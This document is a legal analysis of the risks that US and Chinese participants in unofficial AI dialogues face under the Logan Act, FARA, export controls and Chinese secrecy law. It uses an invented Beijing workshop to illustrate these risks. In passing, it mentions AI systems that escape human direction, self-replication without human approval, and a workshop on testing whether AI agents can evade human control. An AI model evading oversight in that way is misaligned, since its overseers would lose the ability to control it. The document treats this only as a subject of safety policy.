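# Legal risks for participants in unofficial AI talks between the United States and China

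## How unofficial AI talks work and where the law can reach them

In unofficial AI talks between the United States and China, scientists, former officials, company staff and think-tank researchers discuss the risks of the technology without speaking for their governments. One series has run since 2019. Participants have no diplomatic status, so ordinary law applies to them on both sides: US rules on exports, foreign lobbying and classified information, and Chinese rules on state secrets and espionage.

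Diplomats call official contact between governments Track I. A Track II dialogue is a meeting on matters between states among people who do not represent their governments. A Track 1.5 dialogue is an unofficial meeting that serving officials attend in a private capacity. Track 1.5 meetings between the United States and China are continuing. Beijing Review published *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026) in late August 2026. These diplomatic labels do not settle any legal question. A prosecutor in either country would want to know what a person did and on whose behalf.

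Many such meetings run under the Chatham House Rule. Participants may use what they heard but may not reveal who said it or who was present. The Rule is an agreement among participants and does not bind courts or police. Some dialogues use looser terms, keeping remarks off the record but publishing the names of all participants.

"Unofficial" also means something different on each side. In the Brookings podcast episode *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, describes Track II participants as former officials and experts with no government affiliation. That description fits a retired American diplomat better than a professor at a university owned by the Chinese state. The difference matters because several US laws depend on whether a person acted for a foreign government.

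### Three dialogues

Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Hass and R. David Edelman, both former US officials, have taken part for seven years. Edelman attributes the dialogue's survival to mutual interest, since the two governments do not trust each other on these questions. Both sides worry that AI could push them into a conflict neither intended, and that non-state groups could use it for biological weapons or hacking. The dialogue mostly produces ideas for officials, who Edelman says have no time for hundred-hour discussions or fifty-page studies of their own. Hass admits that progress has been uneven and that some rounds seemed to achieve nothing.

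Edelman also says that one reason governments tolerate such meetings is that they keep "total deniability" about the outcome. They can pick up an idea or walk away from it. Edelman does not discuss what this means for participants, but a government that can disown a meeting has made no commitment to protect the people who attended it.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety work more publicly. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit organisation, runs them and brings together senior computer scientists and governance scholars from China, North America and Europe. They mainly produce short statements that participants sign by name. The signatories after a March 2024 meeting in Beijing included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The signatories proposed "red lines" for AI systems. For instance, no system should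 be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or help people build weapons of mass destruction.

The third dialogue comes closest to government business. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, and the China-U.S. Green Fund held the eighth round of their digital economy dialogue in Beijing on 28–31 October 2025. The discussions were off the record, but the two delegations afterwards published a consensus document, *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2025), which lists their members. The Chinese delegation included a dean from Peking University, a professor from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the executive secretary of China's semiconductor industry association.

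It recommends that neither country launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres, and that the two governments open official talks on AI safety, focused on testing methods that work across borders. It also recommends that leading laboratories and safety experts hold a separate high-level dialogue on "loss of control", meaning AI systems that escape human direction. Other recommendations concern the laws that govern unofficial talks. The delegates wanted Washington to consider easing conference visas for Chinese scholars in AI and semiconductors, and they proposed a joint process for removing companies and technologies from export-control lists.

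The delegates also noted that the Chinese word 安全 covers both "safety" and "security" and does not correspond exactly to what Americans mean by "AI security". This makes translation difficult in a seminar, but it is more serious when a participant has to judge whether an official at home might treat a remark about safety testing as a remark about national security.

Publishing statements from a dialogue both helps and hurts its legal position. A signed, public text is good evidence that nobody was hiding anything, but it also gives an investigator the participants' names and the exact requests they made of a foreign government, which a private conversation at Tsinghua would not.

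### The official channel

In October 2025 the digital economy delegates could say that Track II was often the only working venue for serious discussion of these subjects. The governments had tried an official AI dialogue once, under President Biden. Hass calls it "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda and the meeting's purpose.

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to launch new talks on AI safety. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials argued the talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This is a sensible argument to make to sceptical Americans, but a Chinese security officer could cite it as a reason to watch anyone who talks to Americans about AI.

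The talks reported for September took place. On 24 September, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of trade consultations, in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first under the trade mechanism, but the Biden-era meeting came earlier. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the meeting a success, according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

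Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. The two governments made the arrangement regular by agreeing to a continuing dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency, used "artificial intelligence". Both said the next round would be in November. Neither Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, nor Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, found a definition of an incident. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts saw value in the new working groups.

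Whether the November round happened is less clear. Bessent had said that a dialogue in Shenzhen would cover a direct alert channel and the sharing of testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi did meet in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but does not mention a dialogue round. Bessent's summary, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), was that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Five days after the meeting, Gilad Abiri's commentary in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026),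 still described the next round only as set for November. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

An official channel does not make the unofficial ones redundant. Testing methods were on the unofficial delegates' list in October 2025 and on Bessent's in November 2026. This does not prove that the delegates influenced officials, who could have reached the idea on their own, but convenors hope that ideas will pass from unofficial talks to official ones.

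The overlap can also turn into conflict. The same delegates urged both countries to work towards a "minimally viable global governance framework" for AI. In September 2026 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue with China must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described the same division between the leaders in Shenzhen. An American who signed a text like the 2025 one today would therefore be joining Chinese colleagues in a recommendation that the US administration opposes. Disagreeing with the government is legal, but some Americans start to seek legal advice when they do so jointly with people who may report to a foreign government.

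### An invented workshop

The facts that decide a legal case, such as who paid for the hotel or what was on a laptop, seldom appear in a published consensus document. An invented example can supply them. Suppose that an American non-profit organises a two-day closed workshop in Beijing on how to test whether an AI agent can evade human control. A Chinese state university is co-host and pays for rooms and meals. Six people take part:

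- The convenor works for the American non-profit, lives on foundation grants and writes the agenda.
- The lab researcher tests models for dangerous abilities at a US AI company and knows a good deal about them that the company has not published.
- The retired official left the US government five years ago, held a security clearance while there, and still has friends on congressional staffs.
- The postdoc is a Chinese citizen who does machine-learning research at a US university on a temporary visa. A Chinese government scholarship paid for the postdoc's doctorate.
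- The professor teaches at the Chinese university that is co-host, advises a ministry, and sees drafts of AI rules before the public does.
- The engineer builds models at a Chinese AI company on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence.

At each stage of the talks, the wording of at least one law could cover some version of what participants do, even though none of them means to spy, lobby or steal. This does not mean that anyone has gone to prison for it, and the gap between what a law could cover and what people have been imprisoned for varies greatly from law to law.

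The process begins with the invitation. The convenor and the professor trade drafts of the agenda for three months. The university would like the event to end with public recommendations and the convenor to promote them in Washington. The convenor agrees to both without much thought. The US law to check is the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA), which requires people who do political or publicity work for a foreign principal to register publicly. In China, the law on the activities of overseas non-governmental organisations applies to the event itself.

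Before they travel, the Americans and the postdoc rehearse their talks at the postdoc's university, and the lab researcher shows some unpublished test code on the screen. The Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules on sending commercial technology abroad, can already apply, although nobody has left the country. They can apply again when the researcher takes the laptop through the airport. Once the visitors land in Beijing, China's Counter-Espionage Law covers them, and the authorities can bar them from leaving China, which is called an exit ban.

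A productive closed discussion can create legal risks even under the Chatham House Rule. The engineer describes a test that keeps failing, and the lab researcher knows why, but a full answer would again raise issues under the Export Administration Regulations. When the retired official starts to describe how US agencies used to assess Chinese models, he or she has to work out which parts are still classified, because the Espionage Act applies to former officials too. The professor is asked whether Beijing will require tests of this kind and has read the draft rule that answers the question, but China's Law on Guarding State Secrets governs what the professor may say.

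On the second afternoon, the six participants write a joint statement. It calls on both governments to accept each other's test results and asks Washington to relax export controls on software for safety testing. Five of them sign. The postdoc, who has a visa renewal coming up, decides not to. Critics usually raise the Logan Act, a 1799 law against unauthorised dealings with foreign governments, when discussing the legal risk to the American signatories.

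After the workshop, the participants discuss it back home. The convenor and the retired official take the statement to congressional staff, as the university had hoped, so FARA becomes relevant again. The professor briefs the ministry and the engineer briefs the company. Both later get friendly emails from the lab researcher with follow-up questions, and the secrecy law applies to their replies just as it did to what they said at the workshop. An official at the Chinese consulate calls the postdoc, who is back at the US university, and asks for a short written account of the workshop, including a list of the Americans who attended and what each works on. If the postdoc agrees, the relevant law is Section 951, which makes it a crime to act in the United States under a foreign government's direction or control without notifying the Attorney General.

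## The Logan Act: a ban on unauthorised dealings with foreign governments

The Logan Act of 1799 makes private diplomacy a crime for American citizens. Of all US laws, it comes closest to describing what people in an unofficial dialogue are trying to do. But prosecutors have only ever charged two people under it, and neither was convicted.

The Act is now section 953 of the federal criminal code. It prohibits US citizens from communicating with a foreign government, or with its officers or agents, "without authority of the United States" if they intend to influence that government in a dispute with the United States or to "defeat the measures of the United States". A court can impose a fine, up to three years in prison, or both. The offence does not require payment, secrecy or classified information, and it applies even if the foreign government ignores what the citizen says.

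The fullest official reading of these words is *The Logan Act*, a legal opinion that the Justice Department wrote for the Attorney General in December 2020 and made public in January 2025. It shows how government lawyers would argue a case, but no court has ruled on their interpretation.

### Logan's trip to France

In 1798 the United States and France were fighting an undeclared naval war. George Logan, a doctor and Pennsylvania politician, sailed to France on his own initiative with a letter of introduction from Vice President Thomas Jefferson, who led the opposition to President John Adams. Logan held what would now be called Track II talks with the foreign minister, Talleyrand, and other leaders. He told them he was a private citizen and suggested how France could improve relations. Within days the French lifted a trade embargo and released captive American sailors, though they had apparently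 already decided to do so.

Adams and his allies in Congress were furious because they thought Logan had given the French a choice between negotiating with the government in power and waiting for the party that might win the election of 1800. Adams signed the Act in January 1799. The government could not prosecute Logan under it for what he had already done, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. Logan later became a senator, and in 1810 he sailed to England on another private peace mission. The Act was in force by then, but nobody prosecuted him.

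Adams's worry is still the best argument for such a law. If the retired official at the hypothetical Beijing workshop tells the Chinese participants that the next president will probably relax controls on chip exports, and they believe it, Beijing has a reason to concede nothing to the current president.

### Which people the Act covers

The Act could apply directly to the convenor, the lab researcher and the retired official, assuming all three are US citizens. It covers citizens wherever they are, so holding the workshop in Beijing gives them no protection. The professor, the engineer and the postdoc are Chinese citizens and fall outside it. A colleague of the lab researcher who held a green card would also fall outside it, which is an odd result given how many immigrants the industry employs.

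Non-citizens also face some risk. The Justice Department notes in a footnote that the general law on accomplices still applies, so anyone who helps or persuades a citizen to break the Act could face the same punishment. In theory that could include a foreign postdoc who interprets for the Americans, though no prosecutor has ever brought such a case.

It is harder to say which Chinese participants count as officers or agents of their government. A ministry official plainly does. The professor is paid by a state university and advises a ministry but holds no government office, and the Justice Department's opinion does not define "agent". In ordinary legal usage, an agent acts on someone else's behalf and under that person's control. Teaching at a state university does not meet that test, but the professor would probably be an agent if the ministry had sent the professor to sound out the Americans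 and report back. If the Americans did not know about those instructions, they could argue that they did not intend to deal with a government.

A prosecutor might not need to prove that the professor was an agent, because the Act also covers communication carried on "indirectly". An American who talks to the professor in order to get a message to the ministry could therefore be within its wording. This is awkward for convenors, who choose participants partly because officials listen to them. Xue Lan, for example, teaches at Tsinghua University and also chairs an expert committee on AI governance backed by China's science ministry, according to Fox News. The committee role makes Xue a more useful participant, but a prosecutor could also more easily describe a conversation with Xue as an indirect conversation with the ministry.

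It is much harder to argue that the engineer is an agent of the Chinese state, because a company's place on the Entity List does not give its staff that status.

Publishing a joint statement carries less risk than the closed talks behind it. The Justice Department takes "correspondence or intercourse" to mean communication aimed at a particular government or official, with at least the prospect of a reply. A newspaper article about foreign policy does not count, and neither does an open letter unless the circumstances suggest that the writer wanted to start an exchange. The workshop's joint statement looks a lot like an open letter once it is on a website. The two days of closed conversation would be more useful to a prosecutor than the signatures critics point to.

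### What counts as authority

According to the Justice Department, only the executive branch can authorise a citizen to deal with a foreign government. The permission can be informal. A president or secretary of state can give it outright, and officials have sometimes implied it by inviting someone on an official mission or approving a passport for a stated purpose. In 1961, private Americans were bargaining with Cuba over prisoners from the failed Bay of Pigs invasion. Nicholas Katzenbach, a senior department lawyer, wrote at the time that the talks might be of "doubtful legality" if President Kennedy had not indicated that he had no objection.

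The workshop has no such approval. An ordinary passport is not approval for any particular purpose. The retired official's friends on congressional staffs cannot give approval either, because they do not work for the executive branch. If the meeting were Track 1.5, a defence lawyer could argue that serving US officials knew about the discussion and let it go ahead. But those officials would be there in a private capacity, and it is doubtful that they could then grant the authority of the United States. Asking the State Department beforehand would put the convenor in a better position.

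### Whether influencing policy is the forbidden intent

People join these dialogues because they hope to influence governments. Under the Act, the legality of that hope depends largely on the subject.

An attempt to influence a foreign government is criminal only if it relates to "disputes or controversies with the United States". The Justice Department applies this phrase to any specific matter that is the subject of diplomacy between the two countries, including friendly negotiations. General public debate about a topic is not enough for it to qualify. In 1962, the department's lawyers advised that private efforts to free the Bay of Pigs prisoners were lawful, partly because the two governments were not negotiating about them. The department thinks that intending to interfere in a negotiation satisfies the Act's intent requirement even if the citizen wants to help the American side.

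In October 2025 it would have been hard to describe a private discussion of AI testing methods as interference in official talks, because there were none. Testing methods are now on the official agenda, so the same discussion would concern a matter under negotiation. If officials keep adopting ideas from unofficial talks, more of the unofficial agenda will come within the Act's wording.

US controls on chip exports are an easier case. China objects to them, so they are the subject of a dispute on almost any reading. They are also a "measure", which the department interprets as a reasonably concrete policy or action. To "defeat" a measure means to frustrate or obstruct it.

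The 2025 delegates endorsed a call for a global framework for AI governance, which Michael Kratsios of the White House has since opposed. It is less clear whether this endorsement could violate the Act. A prosecutor could argue that Kratsios's view is a US position that the delegates were undermining. A defence lawyer would reply that an official's published opinion is too indefinite to count as a measure of the United States under the Act.

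Four remarks at the workshop show roughly where the line falls:

- The retired official asks the professor whether Beijing will require safety tests. This is probably safe, because asking for information is not an attempt to influence anyone. Senator George McGovern said after a visit to Cuba in 1975 that he had gone "to listen and learn", and the State Department found nothing in the trip that conflicted with the Act.
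- The convenor argues that Washington should relax export controls on testing software. This is an opinion about what the American government should do, and Americans are free to urge their own government to change its policy.
- The lab researcher urges the professor to persuade the ministry to accept American test results. The researcher is trying to influence the Chinese government, through an intermediary, on a subject that the two governments are now discussing. The wording of the Act fits, even though the researcher may want exactly what the US negotiators want.
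- The retired official advises the professor that Beijing should refuse any deal on AI incidents until the chip controls go. This is close to what Congress had in mind in 1799.

Most conversation at a technical workshop resembles the first two remarks, but a dialogue without any remarks of the third kind would hardly be worth attending.

The nearest thing to official guidance on unofficial conferences dates from 1917. The State Department announced that it would not use the Act against people attending unofficial meetings "where peace in the abstract was to be discussed", provided the meetings did not try to interfere in the terms governments would settle. At the same time, it refused passports to Americans who wanted to attend a socialist peace conference in Stockholm, on the ground that some delegates had at least "quasi-official status" from enemy governments. The announcement was a wartime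 press statement that is not binding today, and the United States is not at war with China, but anyone who runs a dialogue would recognise the distinction. A seminar on the principles of AI safety is like the meetings the department was willing to tolerate, while a session that drafts terms for the next official round, with ministry advisers present, is more like the Stockholm conference.

The Act has one exception. Citizens may approach a foreign government, in person or through an agent, for redress of an injury that the government, its agents or its subjects have done to them. In 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson relied on this exception when Colonial Airlines cited the Act as a reason not to appear before a Canadian regulator. The Justice Department thinks the exception would also let the families of hostages negotiate for their release. By the same logic, if China barred the convenor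 from leaving the country, the convenor's relatives could plead with Chinese officials without violating the Act. The exception would not cover the workshop itself, since nobody there is seeking redress for an injury.

### The enforcement record

In 1803 a grand jury indicted Francis Flournoy, a Kentucky farmer, for a newspaper article that favoured an independent western state allied with France. Flournoy apparently fled, and the case went no further. The Justice Department now considers the indictment a mistake, since an article addressed to the public is not correspondence with a foreign government.

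The other defendant was Jonas Levy, a merchant with a grant from the Mexican Congress to build a railway across southern Mexico. A treaty between the United States and Mexico would have given the route to rival American investors, and Levy wrote to Mexico's president, Mariano Arista, urging him to reject it. Secretary of State Daniel Webster supported a prosecution, but the US government dropped the case after Arista refused to hand over the letter. The Congressional Research Service's *The Logan Act* (2018) dates the case to 1853, but the Justice Department's date of 1852 is better because newspapers reported the arrest in February of that year.

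Levy's conduct fit the wording of the Act much more closely than Flournoy's, but the case against Levy still collapsed because a foreign president had the evidence. A prosecutor investigating the workshop could have the same trouble getting evidence that only the Chinese participants had kept, though emails on American servers would be easier to get.

An episode that never led to charges may be more relevant to technical experts. In 1803 the US minister to Spain was seeking compensation for American citizens after the French condemned US ships in Spanish ports. Spain rebuffed the claims by citing legal opinions from several prominent American lawyers. James Madison, then Secretary of State, believed that the lawyers had broken the Act. A Senate committee recommended asking the Attorney General whether to prosecute, but the full Senate never acted. The lawyers had only answered a professional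 question, as a lab researcher might if a Chinese colleague asked whether an American testing standard makes sense.

The government has also used the Act outside the criminal courts. It used the Act to refuse passports in 1917, and later cited it in defending the revocation of the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who had reportedly advised Iranian agents during the hostage crisis that began in 1979. The Supreme Court upheld the revocation in 1981 without deciding whether Agee had broken the Act. In 1950 a court-martial convicted an airman of an offence modelled on the Act, but he had contacted a Soviet embassy and tried to pass on classified information, so his case is weak evidence of the risk to conference guests.

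### Whether a conviction would survive

Only one federal court appears to have seriously questioned whether the Act is constitutional. In *Waldron v. British Petroleum* (1964), a civil case about Iranian oil, the defendants argued that Waldron's contract with Iran's national oil company was illegal under the Logan Act. The judge said that the vagueness of the terms "defeat" and "measures" raised a doubt about the Act's constitutionality, but did not rule on the question. Vagueness matters because the Constitution requires a criminal law to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids. The judge did reject the claim that the Act had lapsed through disuse.

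The other objection concerns free speech. The Act restricts speech according to its content, since discussing chip controls with a Chinese official may be illegal while discussing the weather is not. American courts allow such restrictions only when the government has a compelling reason and the law goes no further than necessary.

Scholars have attacked the Act on these grounds for decades. Curtis Simpson's 1980 article on it was subtitled "May It Rest In Peace". The law professor Steve Vladeck has said that the constitutional problems would deter "even the most zealous prosecutor". A Justice Department task force also called the Act "quite possibly unconstitutional" in 1978 and supported repeal.

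The Act's defenders think a court could uphold it by reading it narrowly. Some of the scholars the Congressional Research Service cites would limit "measures" to a concrete plan or course of action and resolve any remaining doubt in the defendant's favour. Others rely on the required intent to defeat a US policy, which makes it hard to break the law by accident.

The Justice Department adopted much of this reasoning in 2020 and added a precedent. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a law that bars Americans from giving terrorist groups even training and expert advice for peaceful purposes. The department argued that if Congress can restrict that kind of speech for reasons of foreign policy, it can restrict private diplomacy too.

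That comparison is weaker than it looks. The Congressional Research Service noted that Congress and the executive had made detailed findings about how apparently harmless help strengthens terrorist groups, and that no such findings support the Logan Act, which also seems to cover broader categories of speech. In a case about AI, prosecutors would also have to explain why a professor's conversation about testing threatened the US government's own regular talks with China on the subject. The department considered only whether the Act is valid in general. Someone from an AI workshop would argue that their particular prosecution violated their rights, and the department left open whether a prosecution could do so.

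The Act still has legal force. Federal law does not recognise repeal through disuse, so a prosecutor could seek an indictment under it at any time. A conviction for taking part in an ordinary Track II dialogue would be much harder to get and would probably not survive an appeal, but the defendant could spend a great deal on lawyers before reaching an appeal court.

### The Act as a political accusation

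Politicians have invoked the Act far more often than prosecutors have. In 1976, when Richard Nixon returned to China as a private citizen, Senator Barry Goldwater accused him of violating it. In 1980 Senator Bob Dole called for its enforcement after Ramsey Clark, a former attorney general, tried to resolve the hostage crisis in Tehran. In 2015, 47 Republican senators published an open letter warning Iran's leaders that a later president could undo a nuclear deal with Barack Obama. More than 320,000 people signed a petition demanding that the senators be prosecuted. None of these accusations led to charges.

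John Kerry came closer to prosecution. In 2018 Kerry, a former secretary of state, met Iran's foreign minister to help preserve the nuclear deal. Geoffrey Berman, then the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, later said that the Justice Department had pressed his office to indict Kerry under the Logan Act. The office declined, and Berman said that prosecutors in Maryland did too. Vladeck thought Kerry had been trying to preserve the US policy then in force, not defeat it. But under the reading the department adopted two years later, supporting US policy would not necessarily be a defence to the charge of interfering in a dispute. For participants in unofficial talks, Berman's account is the best evidence that someone in government might try to use the Act. It also shows that prosecutors can refuse to bring a case despite career and political pressure.

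Critics of contact with China over AI have so far made complaints that don't involve the Logan Act. On 29 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a public panel at the Capitol on the dangers of AI. Xue Lan and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance spoke alongside American researchers. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) described the event as a rare cross-border discussion. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Sanders was "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", as Domino Theory reported. Representative Pat Harrigan said that Sanders wanted to give China a seat at the table. Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists from the two countries could sit down together, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026).

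None of the critics quoted in these reports mentioned the Logan Act. Press coverage from 2025 and 2026 does not appear to include any accusation that unofficial AI talks violated the Act, although the press could easily have missed a passing remark in a hearing or on social media.

Part of the explanation may be that the Act concerns Americans who try to influence a foreign government, while Bessent and Harrigan were worried about China influencing Americans. Foreign-agent law fits that worry better, and the administration has already turned to it. On 16 September 2026 the Justice Department warned that people who carry out public activities as agents of a foreign power must register or risk up to five years in prison. The warning did not mention AI, but it came two days after Trump described opposition to AI and data centres as a conspiracy that pleased only China (Hampton, 2026, *Trump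 brands AI skeptics 'traitors' as his DOJ threatens prison*).

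## Foreign-agent registration: when carrying ideas home counts as representing a foreign power

The Logan Act does not stop Americans from coming home and urging Washington to adopt an idea they heard in Beijing, but FARA may require them to register first. Congress passed FARA to expose Nazi propaganda. It allows people to lobby for a foreign principal as long as they register with the Justice Department and do it openly, and it makes failing to register a crime.

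Under a literal reading of the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), almost anyone who does what a foreign colleague asks could count as a foreign agent. Prosecutors have used the law far more narrowly, mostly against people who hid money or dealt secretly with foreign officials. No publicly known FARA case concerns unofficial AI talks.

### Who has to register

Almost anybody abroad can be a foreign principal. The term covers foreign governments, political parties, companies, universities and private individuals. In *The Foreign Agents Registration Act's lurking threat to a free press*, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, an American group that defends journalists, notes that it can even cover a US citizen living abroad. At the hypothetical Beijing workshop, the professor, the engineer, the engineer's company and the co-host university are all foreign principals. A prosecutor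 would have to connect the professor to the Chinese government under the Logan Act, but not under FARA.

A person becomes an agent by acting at a foreign principal's "order" or "request", or under its "direction or control". Ordinary agency law requires control, which is a much higher bar than a request. The Reporters Committee gives the example of a mother in Canada who asks her child in the United States to phone that afternoon. If the child thinks it's a good idea and calls, the child has in theory acted at the request of a foreign principal.

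In 1982, a federal appeals court in New York narrowed the meaning of "request" in a case about a group that raised money for Irish republicans. The court said that a request falls "somewhere between a command and a plea" and that identifying one usually depends on the circumstances, including whether the foreign principal picked out particular people to act. A Chinese scientist who tells a conference that Americans should lobby for shared safety tests has made a plea, but if the same scientist emails one American and names the senator to visit, that looks like a request.

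An agent does not have to be paid, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *Foreign Agents Registration Act Enforcement in the Twenty First Century*. People can also become agents by acting for an American organisation that a foreign principal supervises or funds. This could matter to the convenor, because the Chinese university pays for rooms and meals, which may be most of the cost of a two-day workshop. A prosecutor could argue that the convenor is working for the university by following the American non-profit's instructions. The law's wording allows this argument, though it is strained.

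FARA covers only activities inside the United States, so the discussions in Beijing do not require anyone to register, and the risk starts when participants go home. The law mainly covers political activities, meaning attempts to influence US officials, or any section of the American public, on domestic or foreign policy or on the interests of a foreign government. It also covers public relations, handling money for the principal, and "political consulting", which includes advising a foreign principal about American policy. If the professor asks the retired official for regular emails about the mood in Congress, and the official writes them in Washington, a prosecutor could call that consulting. Nationality makes no difference, so the postdoc has the same duties as the Americans while in the United States.

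Agents must name the foreign principal in a public filing, describe the work and report what they earn from it. According to King & Spalding, they must also update the filing every six months, label any material they distribute for the principal, and send the Attorney General a copy of that material within 48 hours. For a think-tank researcher, the label would probably be the most damaging requirement, because an article on AI testing would have to carry a notice that the author was distributing it on behalf of a Chinese university.

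Wilfully failing to register can bring up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. Someone who did not know about the duty has not committed the crime, but the Justice Department can still sue to make them register. It sued Steve Wynn, a casino owner it accused of lobbying the first Trump administration at Beijing's behest, and lost because a federal appeal court held that the duty to register ends when the relationship with the foreign principal does. According to FARA.us' *D.C. Circuit Affirms Wynn Ruling*, people who receive a letter of inquiry from the department might therefore respond by stopping all work for the foreign principal. That would not protect them from criminal charges over what they had already done.

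### The exemptions for scholars and for American interests

FARA exempts people who engage "only" in genuine religious, academic, scientific or artistic pursuits, which could include AI researchers at a workshop. But Justice Department regulations withdraw the exemption from anyone who engages in political activities for the foreign principal.

Suppose the professor asks the lab researcher to give a talk at an American university on why a test for evasive AI agents keeps failing. The exemption covers the talk because it is scientific. If the researcher also ends, at the professor's request, by calling for looser export controls on testing software, the talk becomes political and the exemption no longer applies. Researchers in many fields could keep to the science, but this is harder in AI safety dialogues, where participants usually meet to recommend policy.

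The other useful exemption covers activities "not serving predominantly a foreign interest". The Reporters Committee describes the current exemption as fairly broad, since people have to register only if the work mainly serves a foreign government or political party. An American who writes an editorial praising a private Chinese company's safety testing at the company's request would probably be exempt.

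The exemption is harder to apply when the client is a state university. The current regulation explains it mainly in terms of foreign corporations and their commercial business, which gives little guidance to a non-profit working with a university owned by the Chinese state. The convenor's best argument would be that mutual recognition of test results serves Americans at least as much as China. The two governments' talks on testing methods now support that argument, but an official who thinks Beijing gains more could disagree.

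### The same recommendation, three ways

The convenor can promote the joint statement's call for looser export controls on testing software in several ways, and FARA applies differently to each.

If the convenor finds the workshop persuasive and decides on their own initiative to write about it for an American magazine, they don't have to register. The article is political, since its purpose is to change US policy, but the convenor is nobody's agent, because agreeing with a foreign government is not enough to make someone its agent.

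It would be difficult to prove that the idea was the convenor's own. The emails about the agenda, in which the convenor agreed to promote the recommendations in Washington, would give an investigator evidence of a request. Sending the professor a draft for comment is normal among academics, but it could also look suspicious. Prosecutors mentioned a shared draft in their case against Sue Mi Terry, a Korea specialist whom they charged in 2024.

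**A Senate staff briefing at the co-host's request.** The professor emails the convenor to suggest meeting a particular senator's staff before the next official round, and the convenor arranges it. The professor is a foreign principal who has asked the convenor to do a specific thing, and the convenor has done it in Washington to influence policy. The academic exemption does not apply because the briefing is political. It makes no difference that the convenor is unpaid.

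The convenor could still argue that the briefing mainly served an American interest, or that the email was a suggestion between colleagues and the meeting would have happened anyway. Both defences are reasonable, but someone who needs them should have consulted a lawyer before the meeting. The retired official who comes along should ask whose idea the meeting was, because a request can reach an agent through someone else.

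**A policy paper that a Chinese institute pays for** is the most likely of the three activities to require registration. Here the institute commissions the convenor to write a paper for readers in Washington on why the controls should be relaxed. The contract shows that the institute asked for the work, and the payment makes it harder to argue that the convenor was acting independently. Naming the institute on the cover would help to show that the convenor was not hiding anything, but it would not replace registration. A general research grant that leaves the subject and conclusions to the author is less risky, and a purely technical paper could qualify for the academic exemption.

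A prosecutor is unlikely to charge the convenor over an unpaid briefing. Recent enforcement suggests that the Justice Department wants to reserve criminal cases for conduct closer to spying, although its signals have been inconsistent.

### Enforcement policy since January 2025

On 2 January 2025, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, the Justice Department published a proposed rule to revise its FARA regulations. It had first asked for comments in 2021, according to the law firm Saul Ewing's *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026). The proposal would have narrowed the exemption for work that does not mainly serve a foreign interest. Officials would have weighed all the circumstances, and could have counted the interests of a private company or person abroad as well as those of a foreign government or party. Writing an editorial at the request of a private Chinese AI company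 would have become much riskier.

A month later, in February 2025, the new Attorney General, Pam Bondi, moved in the other direction with a memo that limited criminal charges to "conduct similar to more traditional espionage". She also told the FARA Unit, the office that runs the register, to concentrate on civil enforcement and public guidance, according to Holtzman Vogel's *DOJ Tightens FARA Enforcement*. Prosecutors dropped the foreign-agent counts against Henry Cuellar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, because of the memo, according to FARA.us.

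Other cases went ahead. Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026) found that most public enforcement that year continued investigations begun before the change of administration. David Rivera, a former Republican congressman accused of secretly working for Venezuela, was convicted in May 2026 of conspiracy, money laundering and failing to register as a foreign agent.

In September 2024, prosecutors charged Linda Sun, who had been an aide to New York governors Andrew Cuomo and Kathy Hochul, with acting as an unregistered agent of the Chinese government. They alleged, among other things, that she had kept Taiwanese representatives away from the governor's office. In June 2025 they added fraud and bribery charges. The trial ended in a hung jury late that year, and Saul Ewing understood that prosecutors intended to try her again. Sun held a government job and allegedly took bribes, so her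 case is a poor guide to what might happen to an academic. It does show that the Justice Department will take a FARA case involving China to trial, and that it may not persuade a jury.

In September 2025 President Trump issued NSPM-7, a national security memorandum on domestic terrorism and organised political violence. It directed investigators to look at FARA violations that supported such violence, whether by non-governmental organisations or by Americans with close foreign ties. According to Mayer Brown, it also directed the Justice Department to prosecute all related federal crimes "to the maximum extent permissible by law". An AI workshop has nothing to do with political violence, but the memorandum made FARA a tool for investigating non-profits only seven months after the Bondi memo had restricted its use. Saul Ewing expects more scrutiny of academic institutions and think tanks that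 receive some benefit from foreign actors, and a hotel bill paid by a Chinese university is a small benefit of this kind.

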